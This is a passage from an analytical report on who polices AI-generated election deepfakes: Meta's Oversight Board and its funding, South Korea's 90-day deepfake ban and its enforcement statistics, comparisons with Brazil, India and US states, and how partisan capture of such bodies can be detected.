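The Oversight Board never ruled on one case from Hungary. On 4 November 2025, a political Facebook page posted an eight-second video, apparently made with AI, in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar ranted about automated campaign calls. According to the Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), 209 users reported it within three weeks. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated check found no violation. No fact-checker rated the video. The user whose report Meta had reviewed appealed to the Board, which announced the case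 on 23 April 2026, 11 days after Magyar's party won the election.

Meta may well have been right to leave the video alone. It thought the video was a joke, and nearly half of the roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing ones. More troublingly, Meta also argued that the video needed no label because the user had posted it "well in advance of a critical event". A false impression of a candidate can last longer than five months, and a video can spread again in the last week of a campaign. The European fact-checkers' network EFCSN argued in a comment to the Board that neither satirical intent nor distance from an election should exempt AI-generated content from labelling.

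The Board never answered that argument. On 12 May it announced that the user had deleted the post, which it could therefore no longer review or restore, although a panel had already begun to deliberate. An uploader can apparently end a case this way at any point before the ruling. The Board still ruled on the Haifa video after it disappeared, but in that case Meta had removed it. If the Board could finish a case after a user deletes the post, at least to make recommendations, it would lose less of its work to the people it investigates.

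The Scottish councillor's case took ten months. Roughly six passed before the Oversight Board selected it on 21 May 2026, and four more before the decision on 17 September, according to the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). Meta's experts looked at the video only after the Board selected the case. They found that it needed no label because it was satirical, had little engagement and had not appeared during an election or crisis, according to the Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026). Scotland voted on 7 May 2026, between the post and the ruling, though the councillor was not up for re-election.

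Oversight Board members disagreed about whether the video attacked refugees as a group, which would make it hate speech. They also disagreed about what should have happened if it was not hate speech. The majority would have kept it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority found that label too restrictive and preferred the AI Info label. Another minority would have removed the video, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels.

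The majority's disagreement with Meta over hate speech also predated this case. Meta had read the video as a claim about some refugees, not most or all of them. In 2025 the Board had recommended that Meta treat attacks like this as aimed at the whole group unless the post clearly refers to less than half of it, and Meta refused that June. The September 2026 decision told Meta to take down one video, but its recommendations concerned AI labels and deepfakes, so it left Meta's opposite presumption in place. Moderators who follow that presumption could leave the next such video online.

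### What "implemented" means

The same pattern recurs in Meta's answers to the Board's recommendations on altered media, most of which appear in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026):

| Case | What the Board recommended | Meta's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden video | Cover audio, and acts as well as words, whatever the editing method | Will implement in full |
| Biden video | Label altered media instead of removing it, on every identical copy | Will implement in full |
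| Iraqi Kurdistan recording | Apply the same label to every post with the same altered media | Will implement in part |
| Duterte video | Explain publicly what the different labels mean | Already does this |
| Duterte video | Give fact-checkers a queue of posts similar to ones already checked | Already does this |
| Haifa video | Write a separate rule for AI-generated content | No further action |
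| Haifa video | Apply High Risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Haifa video | Add origin data and invisible watermarks to content from Meta's own AI tools | Will implement in part |

Meta agreed in April 2024 to label every identical copy of altered media. The Board had to ask again in 2025, got a weaker answer, and then found the unlabelled copies of the Haifa video. In February 2026 Meta said it already explained its labels to the public. A month later the Board wrote that its own decisions contained the only detailed public description of the labels. Meta did not fully accept any of the Board's seven recommendations in the Haifa case.

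Both the Board and Meta publish an overall score, and both scores sound better than this. The Board's annual report gives the position at 18 August 2025, and Meta's figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026):

| What the figure counts | Recommendations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board: fully implemented, with published proof | 60 of 315 | 19% |
| Board: fully or partly implemented, with published proof | 107 of 315 | 34% |
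| Board: the above, plus reported progress and claims without published proof | 243 of 315 | 77% |
| Meta: "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" | Share of 326 | 80% |

The Oversight Board publicized the third measure, giving the share as 74 percent, slightly lower than its own table implies. In its five-year review that December, the Board wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations. That wording does not distinguish between work Meta has finished, work in progress and work for which there is only Meta's word. On the strictest measure, Meta had demonstrably carried out about one recommendation in five.

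Meta's 80 percent figure is looser still, because it includes recommendations that Meta is exploring but has not promised to carry out. The Board's table lists 12 recommendations that Meta declined after assessing whether they were feasible.

According to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, a committee of the Board's own members decides which category each recommendation belongs in, using public and internal data from Meta. A high score suits both sides, since the Board wants to demonstrate influence and Meta wants to look responsive. The Board deserves credit for publishing the breakdown, which lets readers look beyond the headline score.

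Under Meta's definitions, a recommendation can be "complete" even if the Board didn't get what it asked for. "Implementing in part" means Meta agrees with the overall aim and will do some related work, and "complete" means it has finished whatever it chose to do. The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 gives several examples, including one about CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow how posts spread. Meta replaced it with its Content Library.

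Outsiders who want to trace a political deepfake across Facebook depend on the new library. The Board recommended that Meta give former CrowdTangle users access to it within three weeks of their application. It would count the recommendation as implemented once Meta supplied a list of those users and proof that at least 75 percent had got access on time. Meta built a new application portal, declined to share the list on privacy grounds and marked the recommendation complete. The Board also asked for a survey in which at least 75 percent of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work. Meta described its feedback sessions and product updates, reported no survey result and marked that recommendation complete too.

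The Board also credits its recommendations with getting Meta to report its enforcement errors. Meta now states that less than 0.1 percent of the content on Facebook and Instagram "was removed incorrectly" in a quarter, and presents this as data on "enforcement precision". The figure divides wrongful removals by everything users posted, hundreds of billions of items, whereas precision usually means the share of removals that were correct. It is compatible with more than 100 million wrongful removals in three months. Nobody can use it to work out what share of removals were wrong without knowing the total number of removals, and it doesn't separate out political content.

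### The money

In March 2026, Meta wrote in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) that the Board had become an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". About two weeks later, Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Platformer's unnamed sources said that Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board.

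Platformer linked these cuts to Meta's wish to save money for AI infrastructure and to its move from human moderators to automated systems, so they may not be a punishment for unwelcome rulings. But cuts create the same problem for a watchdog whether its funder wants to punish it or just save money.

On 28 May the Board announced new funding from Meta. Its co-chair, Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would secure the Board's operations through 2028 and that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases. Reuters put the amount at $13 million. In 2024 Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years to fund the Board through 2027. If the new money has to cover 2028 alone, the Board will have less than half of that yearly amount, unless the trust has savings. Tolomia reported that only part of the money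 for 2028 had reached the Board.

The Board would like to serve other companies, and members have argued that their experience with Meta's rules would be useful to those that build generative AI. Serving them would require changes to the legal documents that govern the Board, and Meta had not moved that process forward, according to Tolomia. Meta can therefore reduce its own payments while the Board has trouble finding other funding. One option that Platformer described was a break with Meta, after which the trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. This would be risky, because no other large platform joined the Board in its first five years.

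Europe's dispute settlement bodies also depend on platforms for money, but the law requires platforms to pay their fees, so Meta cannot respond to an unfavourable decision by ending the arrangement.

### Do the rulings favour Meta?

Meta's funding does not appear to have bought lenient treatment in the cases above. The Board agreed that the Biden and Duterte videos could stay up, but criticised Meta's rule in the first case and its failure to apply a label in the second. It overturned Meta's decisions on the Haifa and councillor videos. In an earlier ruling on the 2024 riots in the UK, it found that Meta should have removed three posts and had been too slow to deploy its crisis measures. In April 2025 it publicly attacked Meta's retreat from fact-checking in the United States and its looser rules on immigration and gender identity.

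The timing of the Board's criticism is better evidence. The Board criticised Meta in 2026 while its own future was under negotiation, when fear for its budget should have made it gentler. In its September ruling on the councillor, it called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (quoted in Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). In October, its co-chairs criticised Meta's election enforcement. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that Meta has bought the Board's opinions.

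The Board's reversals of Meta's decisions do not rule out subtler effects of Meta's funding. The Board picks its cases, and it may pick those in which Meta looks wrong, so the number of reversals is weak evidence of its independence. Harsh rulings also do Meta little harm. Meta loses almost nothing by taking down a video with 5,000 views, and it can refuse recommendations that would cost it more, so it has little reason to pressure the members.

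The effect of funding would more likely appear in the cases the Board never took, or in recommendations it softened so that Meta would accept them. Checking for this would require access to the appeals the Board turned down and to early drafts of its recommendations. A smaller budget can also weaken the Board without changing any member's views. With fewer staff, it would probably hear fewer cases or take longer over them, and ten months is already too long for most elections.

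The Board replies that the trust is irrevocable and that Meta cannot withdraw committed money over a decision it dislikes. This protects the Board from punishment for a ruling while the money lasts, but not from Meta deciding against renewing the funding, which is the decision now under discussion. A member who wants the Board to exist in 2029 therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Meta. The public record contains no sign that anyone has acted on that reason.

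One remedy would be an endowment large enough for the Board to pay its costs from the returns. At a 4 percent annual return, covering the earlier annual budget of $30 million would require an endowment of about $750 million. Another would be to set payments by a formula for ten years at a time, so that no renewal fell due soon after an awkward ruling. Meta would have to agree to either, and the 2026 negotiations moved in the opposite direction.

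### Who can review the Board?

The only internal check on a poor ruling is a rehearing by a new panel. According to the annual report, a recent reform placed the co-chairs among the managers of the company that runs the Board, which brings strategy, budget and operations together. This gives the people who lead the judging more control over the budget, and so more protection from whoever would otherwise control it. But it also weakens the internal check on the co-chairs, because fewer people in the organisation can now question them independently.

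Nobody outside the Board can correct a ruling on its merits except, in some circumstances, a court. An EU user whose post Meta removed on the Board's orders could presumably contest the removal before a dispute settlement body. If that body said the post should be restored, Meta would still have to follow the Board, even if the dispute body had the better argument, because only the Board's order is binding. The Board's trust gave the founding grant to one of these dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, so a user might want to choose a different one.

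The Board could open its judgement to more scrutiny without giving Meta power over it. It could have two panels decide some cases separately and publish how often they disagreed. The three-way split over a label for the councillor video suggests that they sometimes would. It could let outside researchers, under a confidentiality agreement, draw a random sample of the appeals it rejected and report what kinds of political content it was passing over. It could also have people with no stake in the Board's reputation score Meta's responses, with access to Meta's internal data on the same terms.

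An official supervisor would be harder to design. Appeals Centre Europe needs a certificate to do its work under the Digital Services Act, and Coimisiún na Meán can revoke it. The Board needs no certificate, since its authority comes from Meta's consent. It also handles posts from countries whose governments would like to supervise it, and many of its cases concern criticism of those governments. If a state could dismiss members over their rulings, the Board would depend on politicians instead of Meta.

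## What do election authorities' enforcement records show?

South Korea's National Election Commission demanded the removal of more than 10,000 posts over AI-made content before the June 2026 local elections alone. By comparison, the Oversight Board issued 65 decisions in all of 2024. The commission's totals go back to 2024, when the country's ban on campaign deepfakes first applied. They show how active the commission has been, but not how often its decisions were correct.

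### What South Korea bans

In June 2022, some People Power Party candidates used an AI avatar of the president, Yoon Suk Yeol, to make it look as if he endorsed them. The commission could do little, because the election law had no penalty for this. When a parliamentary committee considered the problem in late 2023, it first leaned towards allowing AI content with a clear label. According to *Deepfakes, real votes*, its position changed after one member, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse.

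Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* reports that the National Assembly passed the resulting ban that December. Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act forbids making, editing, distributing, screening or posting realistic AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. Before the 90 days begin, campaigners may use such material if they label it. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won (about $6,800 to $34,000). The 90 days match an older rule on when legislators must stop publishing reports of their work, so the number probably has little to do with how long a deepfake can mislead people.

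A blanket ban still needs a definition. The commission gave its own in the National Election Commission's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), a casebook for candidates and campaigners published in March 2026. A post breaks the ban if it is sound, image or video, if somebody made it with AI, if it is hard to tell from reality, and if it serves a campaign purpose. The casebook's examples show how much turns on small differences:

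| Content in the 90 days before the vote | The commission's reading |
| --- | --- |
| Realistic AI video supporting a candidate, clearly labelled as AI | Banned |
| Picture retouched by hand in an ordinary image editor | Not covered |
| Picture retouched with the AI functions of an advanced editor | May be covered |
| Cartoon character speaking in a candidate's real voice | Covered if the scene as a whole could pass for real |
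| AI-written text, or a screenshot of it | Not covered |
| AI video in which legislators report on their own work | Allowed, unless it amounts to campaigning |
| AI video in which somebody else publicises a legislator's work | Banned |
| AI video urging people to vote, with no party or candidate identifiable | Allowed |

Under the casebook, officials deciding whether something is hard to tell from reality should disregard whether a viewer could spot the fake by studying it closely or by knowing something about the subject, which widens the ban considerably. In May 2025 the commission filed a complaint about images of presidential candidates sitting in cells in prison uniforms. Anyone following the campaign knew that the candidates were not in prison, but under the 2026 casebook that knowledge would not count.

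A month earlier, officials had described the test even more broadly to website operators. They told Naver, Kakao and others at a meeting that an election deepfake was illegal if there was any possibility of voters misunderstanding it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. An operator that took this literally would remove almost any realistic AI image of a candidate.

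That leaves the requirement of a campaign purpose as the main protection for ordinary users. The law does not treat a simple opinion about an election as campaigning, but officials have to tell the two apart post by post. They told the Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why they are interfering with posts made "out of fan support". One AI-generated image from May 2026 showed a man from behind, carrying shopping bags through a market in a party jacket. He looked like Cho Kuk, a candidate in a parliamentary by-election, whose campaign said it had not made the image. Because the image was AI-generated and looked real, its legality depended on whether an unknown person had posted it to win votes.

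### From detection to trial

Since December 2025 the commission has had a 440-person special response team working on false information and defamation. The team uses the government's detection program, Aegis. One official said the commission was "increasingly dependent" on it because staff often could not tell fakes from real footage by eye.

This is especially risky for genuine clips of candidates, which are bound to look real and which campaigns normally post for a campaign purpose. If the detector wrongly flags such a clip as AI-made, the clip appears to meet every part of the definition. Only an official who traces the source can correct the mistake, and the commission has not published how often its staff do so.

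Once staff conclude that a post breaks the law, they usually just send a deletion request, which needs no court ruling. They keep warnings, criminal complaints and requests for investigation for cases that they consider deliberate or malicious. The police then decide whether to send suspects to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges. The table shows how few cases get that far:

| Step | 2024 general election | 2025 presidential election | 2026 local elections |
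| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion requests over deepfakes | 388 | 10,510 | 10,319 by 27 May |
| Warnings | 1 by 9 April | No figure | 32 by 20 May |
| Complaints and requests for investigation | None listed by 9 April | At least one complaint, against three people | 3 by 20 May |
| People investigated by police | No figure | 26 | 87 |
| People sent to prosecutors | No figure | 3 | 26 |

The first two deletion totals come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*, and the 2026 total comes from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The 2026 total ends a week before the vote. The commission had added 1,487 requests in the previous seven days, and at that pace the total would have reached about 11,800 by polling day.

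By 20 May the commission had made 8,832 deletion requests and taken 35 stronger measures, or about one for every 250 requests. Most of the posts may have come from supporters who didn't know the rule, for whom deletion is a milder response than prosecution. But the totals would look the same if the commission had requested deletions on evidence it would not want to defend in court.

The police figures are firmer because they are final. The six-month time limit for prosecuting most election offences ran out on 3 December. According to *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (Choi, 2026), the police sent 30 percent of their deepfake suspects to prosecutors, close to the 32 percent for all election suspects. In the 2025 presidential election, they sent 3 of 26 deepfake suspects. The number of people under investigation for deepfakes more than tripled between the two elections, while deletion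 requests barely passed the earlier total if they continued at their late-May pace.

The other 70 percent of suspects may still have posted unlawful material, because the police can send someone to prosecutors only if they know who made the post and have evidence fit for a trial. A deletion request needs neither, so the police record is a poor check on the requests, even though both apply the same definition of a deepfake.

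A case that begins with deepfakes can also lead to charges for other offences. The Korean broadcaster KNN covered a "deepfake" affair in the campaign of the governor of South Gyeongsang, Park Wan-su. *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져* (Jeong, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged ten of the 12 people the police had referred to them. None of the reported charges is for the deepfakes themselves. Nine people face charges over payments for making promotional videos and three over campaigning as public officials, with some facing both.

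The clearest court result came from Ulsan, where a would-be candidate for head of Nam District posted a fake news report in February 2026 claiming that *TIME* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. AI had generated the newsreader's face and voice. The commission filed a complaint on 9 February, and he withdrew two weeks later. Lee (2026), in *“타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*, reported on 3 December that the Ulsan District Court had fined him 2 million won, about $1,400. Once final, an election-law fine of 1 million won or more also bars a person from standing for office for five years, which probably matters more to a politician than the money.

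The Ulsan case was among the easiest of its kind to judge, because anyone can check whether a magazine chose somebody. Courts have more trouble with the wider offence of publishing falsehoods about candidates. Seoul Shinmun's *“이현령 비현령” 1·2심 널뛰는 ‘선거법 허위사실공표’* (2026) reports that trial and appeal courts keep reaching opposite results, and that legal experts want to confine the offence to facts such as education, career and assets. One conviction for an invented magazine honour is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of requests that no court has reviewed.

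### Why there are several "first" cases

News reports have announced the first enforcement of the deepfake rules at least three times, on different dates. The reports mostly refer to different parts of the law.

Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reports that on 29 May 2025 the election commission filed a complaint against three YouTube channel operators, the first under the 90-day ban. The operators were behind the prison images, which they had posted 35 times on online message boards, and ten videos with AI newsreaders.

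The "first enforcement case" that MLex reported in December 2025 was the fining of two people in North Gyeongsang for not disclosing that their material was AI-made. The 90 days before the June 2026 vote began on 5 March, so they were fined for breaking the labelling duty that applies before that period.

The Ulsan complaint of February 2026 was the third. *Deepfakes, real votes* calls it the first report to the police since the deepfake provisions became law, which seems inconsistent with the complaint of May 2025. Lee's narrower description fits the dates. Lee describes it as the first complaint under a separate provision that increases the penalty for using an unlabelled deepfake to publish a falsehood about a candidate.

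The commission had taken action before any of the three. Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases* lists one warning, two requests to comply with the law and 384 deletion requests over deepfakes by 9 April 2024, the day before that year's general election.

The same confusion affects penalties. Korea JoongAng Daily reports a maximum of five years in prison or a fine of 30 million won for manipulated videos. That is lower than the penalty for breaking the 90-day ban and the same as the penalty for the ordinary offence of publishing falsehoods to get somebody elected. A person who posts a realistic fake in April could be charged with either offence or both.

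### What the totals leave out

Between 2024 and 2025, deletion requests over deepfakes in South Korea rose 27-fold. Deepfakes surely became more common, but the number of requests also depends on how many people are looking, what software they use, how broadly they read the rule, and how long the campaign lasts. The 2025 election took place about 60 days after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. If the election commission's count covers only those 60 days, the commission made about 175 requests a day in 2025, compared with at most 123 a day between 5 March and 27 May 2026. By that measure, enforcement slowed in 2026, although the commission had a larger operation and better software.

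The commission's data also contain no record of posts that staff examined and cleared. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* gives figures that the commission supplied to a legislator, Jung Heeyong, for the four national votes from 2022 to 2025. They list 10,898 deepfake violations, which is exactly the sum of the 388 deletion requests of 2024 and the 10,510 of 2025, so "violation detected" and "deletion requested" are the same count. The figure therefore reflects the commission's own opinion of each post, not established violations.

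Deepfakes are also a small part of what the commission takes down. The same data list 251,379 illegal posts, of which 176,226 broke the rules on publishing opinion polls. Platforms and users have removed all but 11,105 of the posts, a compliance rate of about 96 percent. These removals make the commission's decisions harder to audit, because outsiders can't check whether a deleted post broke the law unless the commission kept a copy and is willing to show it.

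Korean platforms took 3.5 days on average to delete a post, and overseas platforms took 13.6 days. The official campaign for the June 2026 elections lasted 13 days, so at that average, a request sent to an overseas platform on the first day would have taken effect after the vote. These averages cover illegal election posts of every kind, so deepfakes may have come down faster or slower.

The percentages in Jung's data don't match the accompanying counts. The stated share of posts that stayed up on Facebook and Instagram is 9.5 percent, but the counts are 8,338 out of 79,671, or 10.5 percent. For X, the stated share is 10.3 percent and the counts give 11.8 percent. The commission may have divided by a different total. The differences are small, but nobody outside the commission can tell which figures are right.

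Jung used the data to argue for stricter duties on foreign platforms. The interior ministry cited the rising total in May as a reason for faster deletion. Politicians thus question the commission much more about illegal posts that stay up than about lawful posts that come down, so an official who wanted to avoid criticism would ask for more deletions.

A sampled audit would supply the missing error rate. Independent reviewers could re-examine 1,100 of the 2026 requests, a large enough sample for a useful estimate, in about 180 hours at ten minutes per post. Posts whose origin is hard to trace would take longer, but the job would still be small for a body that assigned 440 people to find the posts in the first place.

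### How somebody can contest a request

An older English text of the *Public Official Election Act* requires objections to a deletion request to be filed within three days with the same commission that made the request. This is even less independent than a platform's appeal team, who may not be the same people who made the first decision. The commission publishes no figures on how many people object or how many succeed.

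Court challenges are slow. On 13 April 2020, two days before a general election, the Daejeon election commission asked the operator of Womad, a women's online community, to delete three posts. *Victory for Free Speech* (2026), by Open Net, a Korean group that campaigns for online freedom of expression, reports that the posts criticised media bias against female candidates and condemned an attack on a female campaigner. The commission considered them unlawful gender-based disparagement. Open Net sued on the operator's behalf that December.

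The Daejeon High Court ruled for the commission in April 2023. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside on 11 December 2025 and sent the case back (*정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소*, 2025). Open Net explains that the court required the disparagement to relate directly to a candidate and to be clearly intended to influence the result. By then the operator had waited five years and eight months, and South Korea had held two presidential elections, a general election and a round of local elections. The commissions had made their requests in all of them under the broader reading.

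The Womad posts were not deepfakes, but the case matters for deepfakes because it shows that court review can uncover errors in enforcement. The Supreme Court found that the commission had misread its rule, and the commission had presumably applied that reading to other posts whose writers never sued. The lawsuit concerned three posts, while the commissions ordered 53,716 deletions in that election by Open Net's count. An earlier Open Net statement about the lawsuit gives 54,716, and one of the two is probably a typing error. Figures that Open Net obtained through freedom of information requests show that deletions were increasing before deepfakes became an issue, with the total for presidential elections rising from 7,159 in 2012 to 86,639 in 2022.

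Nobody knows whether the commission has misread the deepfake rule in a similar way. Finding out will take a lawsuit, and few people will spend five years in court defending an AI picture of a politician. Open Net (2025) has instead asked the Constitutional Court to strike down Article 82-8 itself.

### The ballot shortages of June 2026

The commission's standing fell sharply on polling day, 3 June, for reasons unrelated to AI. Of about 14,300 polling stations, 50 ran short of ballot papers and voting paused at 22 of them. Ho and Chen (2026) write in *From 130% Turnout to Chinese Interference* that some voters never got to vote. The chair of the commission resigned and President Lee Jae-myung ordered an investigation. The authorities found no evidence of ballot tampering, but small protests demanding a new election continued in Seoul and elsewhere.

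By 22 October, a special prosecutor had identified 36 city, county and district commissions that entered false figures for hourly turnout, six more than before, according to Kim (2026) in *선관위 특검, 투표자 수 통계 허위 입력 6곳 추가 확인…총 36곳*.

The deletion counts also come from the commission alone, and the public now has less reason to trust its figures, though there is no sign that anyone falsified the counts. This distrust helps spread the deceptions that the commission is supposed to stop. Ho and Chen describe false claims that turnout had reached 130 percent because of Chinese voters, when the official national figure was 61 percent. When the commission asks a platform to delete such a claim, it is also defending itself, and people who already distrust it will see the deletion as proof.

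Ballot shortages are easier to notice than mistaken deepfake requests. The shortages affected about 0.35 percent of polling stations, and the chair lost his position because voters were standing in line when the ballots ran out. If the commission had been wrong about 0.35 percent of its deepfake requests, the mistakes would have affected 36 posts. Each mistake would have been visible to one user and perhaps a few followers, and no total would have included it.

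### Brazil, India and the United States

Other countries divide the work differently. The rules and cases below predate the 2026 elections in Brazil, India and the United States, so they show how each system works but not how it performed this year.

| Country | Who decides | Time allowed for removal | How to challenge a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Election commissions | Average of 3.5 days on Korean platforms, 13.6 on overseas ones | Objection to the same commission within three days, then the courts |
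| Brazil | Electoral judges | Two hours after notice, or one hour close to the vote | Appeal to a higher electoral court, normally within 24 hours |
| India | Election Commission; courts in separate cases | Three hours for a party that the commission notifies | Petition to a High Court or the Supreme Court |
| US states | Prosecutors, state commissions or judges, depending on the state | Depends on the state and on any court order | Ordinary appeals |

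In Brazil, a special branch of the judiciary judges AI-generated political content. Three of the seven members of its highest body, the Superior Electoral Court, also sit on the Supreme Court. In Resolution 23.732 of February 2024, the electoral court banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown consented. Other AI-made campaign material must be labeled. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to stand or, if elected, the seat.

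In Brazil, a party, candidate or prosecutor brings the case and supplies the evidence. Under the 1997 Elections Law, the accused has 48 hours to answer, the judge then has 24 hours to decide, and the loser has 24 hours to appeal. Judges can order urgent removals before hearing the other side. This process is much quicker than the Womad case, which took five years. Every removal that starts this way leaves a case file with a named judge and written reasons, so an outsider can count the cases, read them and see how many a higher court reversed. The reversal rate would be skewed because losers choose which rulings to appeal, but even this measure is unavailable for South Korea.

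The Brazilian court has also found that ruling case by case is too slow to deal with copies. In Resolution 23.714, issued ten days before the October 2022 presidential run-off, it let its president extend a ruling by the full court to identical content elsewhere without a new case. Platforms that miss the removal deadline pay 100,000 to 150,000 reais an hour. As with Korean deletion requests, somebody has to decide whether a post is identical, and the person who posted it has had no hearing. An audit of the Brazilian system should therefore sample the copies as well as the original cases, because software may treat a copy as identical even when an added fact-check reverses its meaning.

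India's Election Commission is closer to the Korean model, but it relies more on the political parties. In May 2024, during the general election, it told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. In October 2025, before the state election in Bihar, it also required labels on AI-made images to cover at least 10 percent of the visible area. The three-hour limit is short enough to matter in a campaign, but it leaves a party almost no time to trace a video's source or argue that it is genuine.

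The commission can also send orders to platforms. In April 2024 it told X to remove four posts by politicians and parties. X hid them in India until the end of the election period, but said publicly that it disagreed, published the orders and called on the commission to publish all future ones. The orders did not concern deepfakes, but they are useful evidence about transparency because the public saw the commission's reasons only after X published the orders. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the government might not have done so.

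Indian courts hear separate cases, such as the Delhi dispute over the posts that showed the chief minister as a liquor vendor. A judge's order in these cases is public and can be appealed, so two similar videos can leave very different records depending on whether the offended politician complained to the commission or went to court.

In the United States no single body enforces rules on AI in campaign advertising. Texas made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to harm a candidate or influence the result, so local prosecutors and then juries decide these cases. Wisconsin's 2024 law requires a disclosure on campaign advertisements containing AI-made material, and the state's Ethics Commission enforces it with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Florida's 2024 law lets people complain to the Florida Elections Commission. In 2025 a federal judge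 struck down a California law on election deepfakes. Adding up cases across states would mix criminal trials, small civil penalties and disputes over missing labels.

Several bodies handled the best-known American case at the same time. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. A political consultant admitted commissioning the calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone networks, fined him $6 million for faking the caller's number. New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025.

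The two outcomes do not contradict each other, since the jury and the regulator applied different laws. But an enforcement table would list a large fine and 22 failed charges, and a reader could not tell from either number whether the state had been right to prosecute. Nobody disputed that the voice was fake or who had ordered it, only whether the calls broke the law. Unlike the Korean officials who send deletion requests, the jurors heard the defendant's answer before they decided.

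## How can partisan capture be detected and prevented?

Partisan capture is control or influence that makes a body's decisions favour one party, regardless of the merits. A captured body can still meet its deadlines and publish its reasons. A party can also capture a body without giving its members orders, by choosing people who already see disputes its way. An election authority's decision totals do not show whether it favours one party, and even a complete list of its decisions might not.

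### Routes to capture

Appointments are the most direct route to partisan capture. Whoever chooses the members can choose sympathisers, and whoever is responsible for filling seats can stop the body from working by leaving them empty. Pressure through funding works more slowly. A legislature can cut an authority's budget after an unwelcome ruling without mentioning the ruling, and Meta's hold over the Oversight Board's funding creates a similar risk.

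A party can also skew the results from outside by choosing what to complain about. Suppose activists report 10 percent of party A's innocent posts and 40 percent of party B's, and the platform wrongly removes 5 percent of reported innocent posts. An innocent post from party B is then four times as likely to be removed (2 percent against 0.5 percent), even though the platform treats every report alike.

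Officials with more cases than they can handle have to choose which to pursue, and they can favour a party through those choices even if every ruling is correct. South Korea's election commission sends thousands of deletion requests but files very few criminal complaints, so a bias in who faces a complaint would hardly show in its totals. An authority can also favour a party by using technicalities to reject complaints from the other side.

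Deadlock can also help a party if a body needs votes from both sides and a tie means no action. A party that breaks the rule more often gains more from ties, even when the ties occur at random.

### Why unequal sanctions do not prove bias

People who suspect capture usually point out that a body punishes one party more than another. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a *Nature* study that explains why this is weak evidence. Mosleh and four co-authors identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

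The researchers then compared what the two groups had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites for trustworthiness, and the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to sites they rated as low-quality. Fact-checkers may lean left, so the team also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the gap was again about fourfold. Even a platform with a neutral rule against misinformation would probably have suspended more Trump supporters.

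The study does not show that Twitter was neutral, and Mosleh and colleagues say they cannot rule out bias. Links to low-quality news sites are only a proxy for breaking Twitter's rules, and the company suspended accounts for many other reasons. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, it removed more than 70,000 accounts it connected with the QAnon conspiracy theory. The figures could also have been much the same if Twitter had treated Trump supporters somewhat more harshly for the same conduct.

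A simple example separates the two explanations. Two parties each post 1,000 items, and party A breaks the rule twice as often as party B. A neutral body catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly sanctions 5 percent of everything else, whichever party posted it:

| | Party A | Party B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts that break the rule | 200 | 100 |
| Violations sanctioned | 180 | 90 |
| Innocent posts sanctioned | 40 | 45 |
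| All sanctions | 220 | 135 |
| Innocent share of sanctioned posts | 18% | 33% |
| Sanctioned share of innocent posts | 5% | 5% |

The body has treated both parties identically, yet each can make an accurate complaint. Party A received 63 percent more sanctions than Party B, while a third of Party B's sanctioned posts had broken no rules, nearly twice Party A's share.

A larger share of party B's sanctioned posts are innocent because party B breaks the rule less often. The same effect can make a good detector flag mostly innocent posts. To lower party B's share to 18 percent, the body would have to wrongly sanction only 2.2 percent of its innocent posts, while still sanctioning 5 percent of party A's. To give both parties 220 sanctions, it would have to sanction 130 of party B's innocent posts, or 14 percent. Equalizing either measure would therefore require the body to discriminate between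 the parties' innocent posts.

Sanction totals can also hide bias. If the body wrongly sanctioned 10 percent of party B's innocent posts and 5 percent of party A's, party A would still look like the victim, because it would have 220 sanctions to party B's 180.

### Better tests

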